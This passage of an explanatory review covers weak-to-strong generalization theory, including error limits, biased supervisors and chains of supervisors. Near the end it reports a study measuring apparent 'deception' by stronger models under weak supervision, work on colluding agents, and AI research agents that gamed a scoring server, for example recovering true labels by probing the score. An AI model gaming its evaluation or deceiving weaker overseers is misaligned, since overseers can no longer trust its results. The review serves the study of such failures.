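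Both are linear classifiers with far more features than training examples, and a single hidden direction determines the true answer. The teacher learns from $n$ true labels and picks up only a trace of this direction. The student gets many more examples with the teacher's labels, and its features emphasise the true direction more strongly. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of true signal to everything else in a classifier's score, its accuracy is

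$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan \lambda$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The student's ratio grows without limit when it has enough of the teacher's labels, but with too few the student also does no better than chance.

Medvedev and colleagues, however, concluded that a strong student cannot boost a teacher that is barely better than chance. Their own model suggests how both results can be true, because their limit concerns squared error, while Wu and Sahai measure accuracy. In the earlier example of a teacher with an error of 0.9, the student that drops all the noise still has an error of 0.81, because its predictions are ten times too small. But those predictions always have the right sign, so the student makes no mistakes as a yes-or-no classifier.

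If the truth and the noise are independent Gaussian variables, the teacher in this example has the right sign only about 60% of the time. With a teacher error of 0.99, it has the right sign 53% of the time, and the idealised student still gets every sign right. The limit therefore matters for a student that must get the size of an answer right, and much less for one that only has to choose between two answers. The limit may not apply to Wu and Sahai's teacher, because that teacher learns from few examples and need not be shrinkage-optimal.

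Wu and Sahai's result does not extend to every poor teacher, because a student whose features are no better than the teacher's will also guess if the teacher guesses. They also expect the student to start imitating its teacher once the student has many more training examples than features.

### Gains without a stronger student

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can reach a lower squared error than its teacher even when both have exactly the same features. Both are linear models with $p$ features. Each finds the smallest weights that fit its training data exactly, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from $m$ new examples labelled by the teacher.

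If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels fully determine the teacher's weights and the student becomes an exact copy. If $m$ is smaller, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the smallest one keeps only part of what the teacher learned. It tends to keep more of the directions in which the inputs vary most. The student loses some of the truth and some of the teacher's error, so it outperforms the teacher when the error is more concentrated than the truth in the directions it loses. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses both in the same proportion and does not improve on the teacher.

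In simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 examples, the student began to beat its teacher at about 17 examples in one setting and 38 in another, where the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. In both settings the gain must vanish once the student has 400 examples. With noisier labels in the second setting, the student beat its teacher with only one or two examples, then did worse than the teacher, and then beat it again from about 29.

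Zeinalpour and Najafi then applied the idea to Medvedev and colleagues' networks with linear units, this time training the student to the end. In this setup, the student does need more units than its teacher. It copies the teacher exactly if its units and its training examples both outnumber the input dimensions. Otherwise, the scarcer of the two, the "active bottleneck", determines how much of the teacher's error the student drops. When examples are scarcer, the student gains only if their number falls within a certain range. When units are scarcer but numerous enough to make a gain possible, the student needs a minimum number of examples, and any beyond that only help.

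There is some evidence of the same pattern in language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

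## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold when people supervise stronger models

The teacher in Medvedev and colleagues' paper makes mistakes only because its network has too few units. Most of its errors are complicated patterns, which the student learns late. People make random slips, but they also have biases. A rater who prefers long or flattering answers will make the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

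### Biased supervisors

Suppose a teacher's predictions equal the truth plus 0.4 times an unrelated pattern, which represents its bias. The truth and the pattern each have size 1, so the teacher's error is 0.4² = 0.16. Once a student has learned the truth, its error depends on the share $s$ of the bias that it has also learned:

$$L_{ST} = 0.16\,s^2$$

A student that learns the bias as fast as the truth ends up with $s = 1$ and gains nothing. If it has learned half of the bias when training stops, its error is 0.04. If it learns the bias so slowly that $s$ is still close to 0, it removes nearly all of the error.

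The limit on the student's error, 0.0225 here, does not apply because this teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. Multiplying the teacher's predictions by 0.86 lowers the teacher's error to 0.138 and makes the limit apply, but the student's error still depends mainly on how much of the teacher's bias it learns. That error is 0.138 if the student learns all of the bias and 0.019 if it learns none.

Whether early stopping helps when humans supervise a model therefore depends on how quickly the model learns their biases. A preference for long answers is a simple pattern, so the model would probably learn it early, and early stopping would not remove it.

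*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a more general version of this for linear regression. It shows that the student copies the teacher's error in the directions it learns and greatly reduces it in the others. If the teacher cannot represent part of the truth, the student can also lose that part, even where it could have learned it from true labels. More teacher-labelled data helps the student fit the labels but does not correct them. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), students that imitate a teacher's outputs can likewise keep its systematic errors however much data they have.

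In Wu and colleagues' result, students learn well even from some teachers whose error never shrinks, but those teachers went wrong by fitting random noise, because their penalty on large weights was too small. These errors are spread over many directions, and a student with a suitable width and penalty can avoid learning most of them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) likewise proves that a student can make up for a teacher whose penalty is too small.

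Wu and colleagues also found gains when the teacher's main problem is bias in the statistical sense, meaning the part of the truth that a model misses because it has too few units or too strong a penalty. In every case, the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's only if the student effectively fits fewer directions than the teacher. These results are encouraging when the supervisor is inconsistent, but they don't show that a student can correct a supervisor who is consistently wrong.

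### Unfamiliar and unbalanced data

The theorems also assume that the teacher labels the same kind of data it learned from, but people supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge work unlike anything they had seen.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of digital corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it trains. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no information about which one that was. In tests on images, text and preferences, RAVEN improved on the best rival method by 33% to 57%.

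RAVEN trains first on answers its teachers agree on, which works when the teachers make different mistakes. Human raters who share a bias would agree on some wrong answers, and RAVEN would train on those first. Li and Cai's example of two worlds with identical unlabelled data also shows that no such method can always find the right teacher.

Another problem arises when a misleading clue is more common in one dataset than in another. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model may rely on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with linear models on pretrained features. Let $\eta_T$ be the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data, $\eta_S$ their share in the student's data and $\eta$ their share in the test.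 If the student has unlimited teacher labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its teacher, its gain is proportional to

$$q + M\left[(\eta - \eta_T)^2 - (\eta_S - \eta_T)^2\right]$$

where $q$ is the number of background features the teacher uses and $M$ measures how clearly they separate usual from unusual examples. When $\eta_S = \eta_T$, the gain is always positive. With $\eta_T = 0.4$, $\eta_S = 0.1$ and a balanced test, the bracket equals 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its teacher whenever $M$ is more than 12.5 times $q$. More labels cannot fix this.

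Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, training the student on more balanced data reduced its gain. Liu and colleagues had more success retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes disagreement less when the label is doubtful. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, without anyone having to identify the unusual examples.

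### Students that start with knowledge

The limit on the student's error assumes that its last layer starts from zero. Developers usually continue training a language model from its pretrained weights, so its predictions already contain some knowledge. In the simple networks, if a student starts with an amount $b_k$ of direction $k$ and the teacher's labels contain $c_k$, then after time $t$ the student has

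$$c_k + e^{-\lambda_k t}\,(b_k - c_k)$$

In fast directions the student soon adopts the teacher's view, while in slow ones it keeps its own for much longer.

Suppose half of the truth, by squared size, lies in fast directions and half in slow ones. The teacher has learned the fast half perfectly and none of the slow half, so its error is 0.5. A student that starts from zero can't improve on this, because the labels contain no information about the slow half. A student that has already learned the slow half needs to learn only the fast half. If it stops training at the right time, its error is close to zero, below the 0.19 limit for students that start from zero. If it trains for too long, it gradually unlearns the slow half and its error rises to 0.5.

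In the most extreme case, the student is better than its teacher before the teacher starts training it. Medvedev and colleagues compare this to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese names from someone who doesn't speak Chinese.

This exception allows larger gains but does not show when they occur. Two papers from 2026 model pretraining more directly. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the student is a two-layer reward model. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one hidden direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a space of $s$ dimensions out of $d$. A teacher that specializes in one task supplies the labels.

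Awano and Suzuki proved that the student can find the right direction for that task with about $s^{3/2}$ examples. If $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding guarantee for training the teacher needs about ten billion examples in the easiest case the theorem covers. The student also keeps its features for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward can damage them when the tasks are similar. The theorem explains how a weak teacher can, with relatively few examples, bring out knowledge that a student already has. This is a weaker result than correcting the teacher's mistakes, because the theorem does not guarantee that the student finds the direction more accurately than its teacher did.

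Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied concepts with no linear or quadratic trend to guide learning. They adapted an earlier proof to show that a randomly initialized student learns essentially nothing about such a concept, even from true labels, if the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension. But a student that starts close enough to the truth can learn from a biased teacher. At distance $r$ from the truth, training pulls the student toward it with strength at least $\mu r$, while the teacher's bias pushes back with strength at most $\phi$. The student is therefore guaranteed to improve only until $r$ falls to about $\phi/\mu$.

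For three typical networks, the proof guarantees this only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, depending on the network, although in simulations a start about 50 degrees away could still work. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language model families. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

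These findings are consistent with Medvedev and colleagues' proof that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. That proof concerns simple targets and unlimited data. For harder concepts, pretraining seems to matter a great deal, but in both newer theories the teacher's errors still limit what the student is guaranteed to achieve.

### Chains of supervisors

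Plans to bootstrap alignment rely on a chain of students, each of which teaches the next. The limit for a single student does not apply to the last one, because it need not be shrinkage-optimal with respect to the *first* teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues therefore proved a separate limit for chains, using the same geometry as before:

1. The first teacher is shrinkage-optimal, so its squared distance from the zero predictor is at most $1 - L_{TE}$.
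2. Each student lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to its own teacher. It therefore cannot be further from zero than its teacher is, and the same is true of every later student.
3. The truth is at distance 1 from zero. The last student must therefore be at least $1 - \sqrt{1-L_{TE}}$ away from it, which gives

$$L_{ST} \;\ge\; \left(1-\sqrt{1-L_{TE}}\right)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}L_{TE}^2$$

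| Error of the first teacher | Limit for one student | Limit for a chain of any length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.000025 |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

For a good first teacher, the limit for a chain is about a quarter of the limit for one student, and adding more students does not lower it further. The proof does not establish that any chain reaches this limit, but it rules out turning a very poor first teacher into an accurate final student through a chain, whatever features the students have and whenever each one stops training.

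The conditions are the same as before, so a chain of pretrained models can do better if each model brings its own knowledge. This may be why intermediate models helped OpenAI's chess students. People could also check each model against new evidence before using it as a teacher, which would add information that the proof leaves out. But a chain offers no special protection against bias, because if every student quickly learns the first teacher's bias, the last student will have it too.

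### Students that do more than fit labels

In all these theorems, the student only fits labels. Medvedev and colleagues mention other ways to outperform a teacher, such as searching more possibilities before answering or learning through self-play, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did in the 1950s. Their theory does not cover these methods or a student with a second objective that conflicts with its teacher's.

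Average error is a poor measure of safety. If one request in 10,000 gives a model a chance to do serious harm, failing on all of those requests lowers its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The average also doesn't show whether the failures occur where a supervisor would notice them.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested where stronger models go wrong under weaker supervision. Small language models taught larger ones to prefer harmless responses, while a second objective conflicted with this training. In one version, the second objective pushed the larger model further toward a harmful response whenever it already favoured one. In a more realistic version, the larger model also learned from examples of helpful responses.

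The researchers then took the questions that a student answered correctly without the second objective but incorrectly with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes on which the teacher had less than 75% confidence in the right answer, while the larger model had at least 75% when trained on true labels. These are questions that the larger model could have answered confidently and the teacher did not. In the reward-modelling tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. They rose as the gap between teacher and student widened.

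Training only on correct, confident labels did not lower the scores. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student helped somewhat, perhaps because it could correctly answer some questions that the first teacher could not.

"Deception" is a stronger word than the experiment supports. Where the teacher's labels are uncertain or wrong, they do little to steer the student toward the right answer, so a competing objective should have the most effect there even if the student has no information about the teacher's knowledge. This would also explain why removing the doubtful labels did not help, since the student then had no guidance on those questions. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deceive, because in the case they examined the scores grew faster than the share of questions that only the student knew. They accept that the results without a competing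 objective are ambiguous. A supervisor would find these mistakes hard to catch whatever their cause.

Later work looks for warning signs and remedies. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures how often a strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is uncertain. Of the factors it examines, variance in the strong model's predictions is most closely associated with these cases. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a weaker model trained for honesty gives stronger models word-by-word feedback on their actions, including in situations where several AI agents could work together to deceive. This is closer to real oversight than labelling a fixed set of examples, because the stronger models' behaviour determines what the weaker model evaluates.

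### AI agents that look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

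The best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on coding, with 0.47. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain that the second-best method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. Several other methods also used the student's existing knowledge. One asked the untrained student for its preferences, used them to estimate where the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected those labels.

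The agents relied on a server that held the true labels and returned the PGR of each attempt, as often as they asked. Supervisors of a superhuman model would not have this feedback. Wen and colleagues say that the test set therefore partly served to choose methods, so the PGR of 0.97 is probably too optimistic.

Some agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out the true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. After the researchers patched the system, agents found new ones.

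Anthropic then used its production training system to try one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method corrects labels using the student's own preferences. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best and give it a PGR of 0.78, so it was apparently not the one that scored 0.97. The gain on Sonnet 4 was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, because the student's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked for those preferences in only one simple way, and they suspect that a better way would have helped.
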